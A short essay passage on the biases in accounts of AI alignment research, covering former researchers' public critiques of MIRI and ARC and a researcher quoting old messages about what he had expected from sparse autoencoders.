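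People who leave have more freedom to write, and sometimes more reason to. Demski needed funding, which gave him a reason to announce that he had lost his job. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a critical account of working there in 2021, several years after she left. Such accounts can contain details that an employer wouldn't publish, but we can't compare them with the views of colleagues who stayed and wrote nothing. Matolcsi's critique of ARC is an exception because his former colleagues supported and answered it in public.

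Memories also change once people know how an agenda turned out. In the discussion of DeepMind's negative results, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said he had never expected autoencoders to reveal a model's true concepts, and had only hoped that a rough understanding would be useful. To show that he wasn't inventing this afterward, he quoted private messages he had sent to Nanda and a description of his research from April 2024. Few researchers have a reason to publish such messages, and those who had privately expected much more from the method have an incentive to withhold them.
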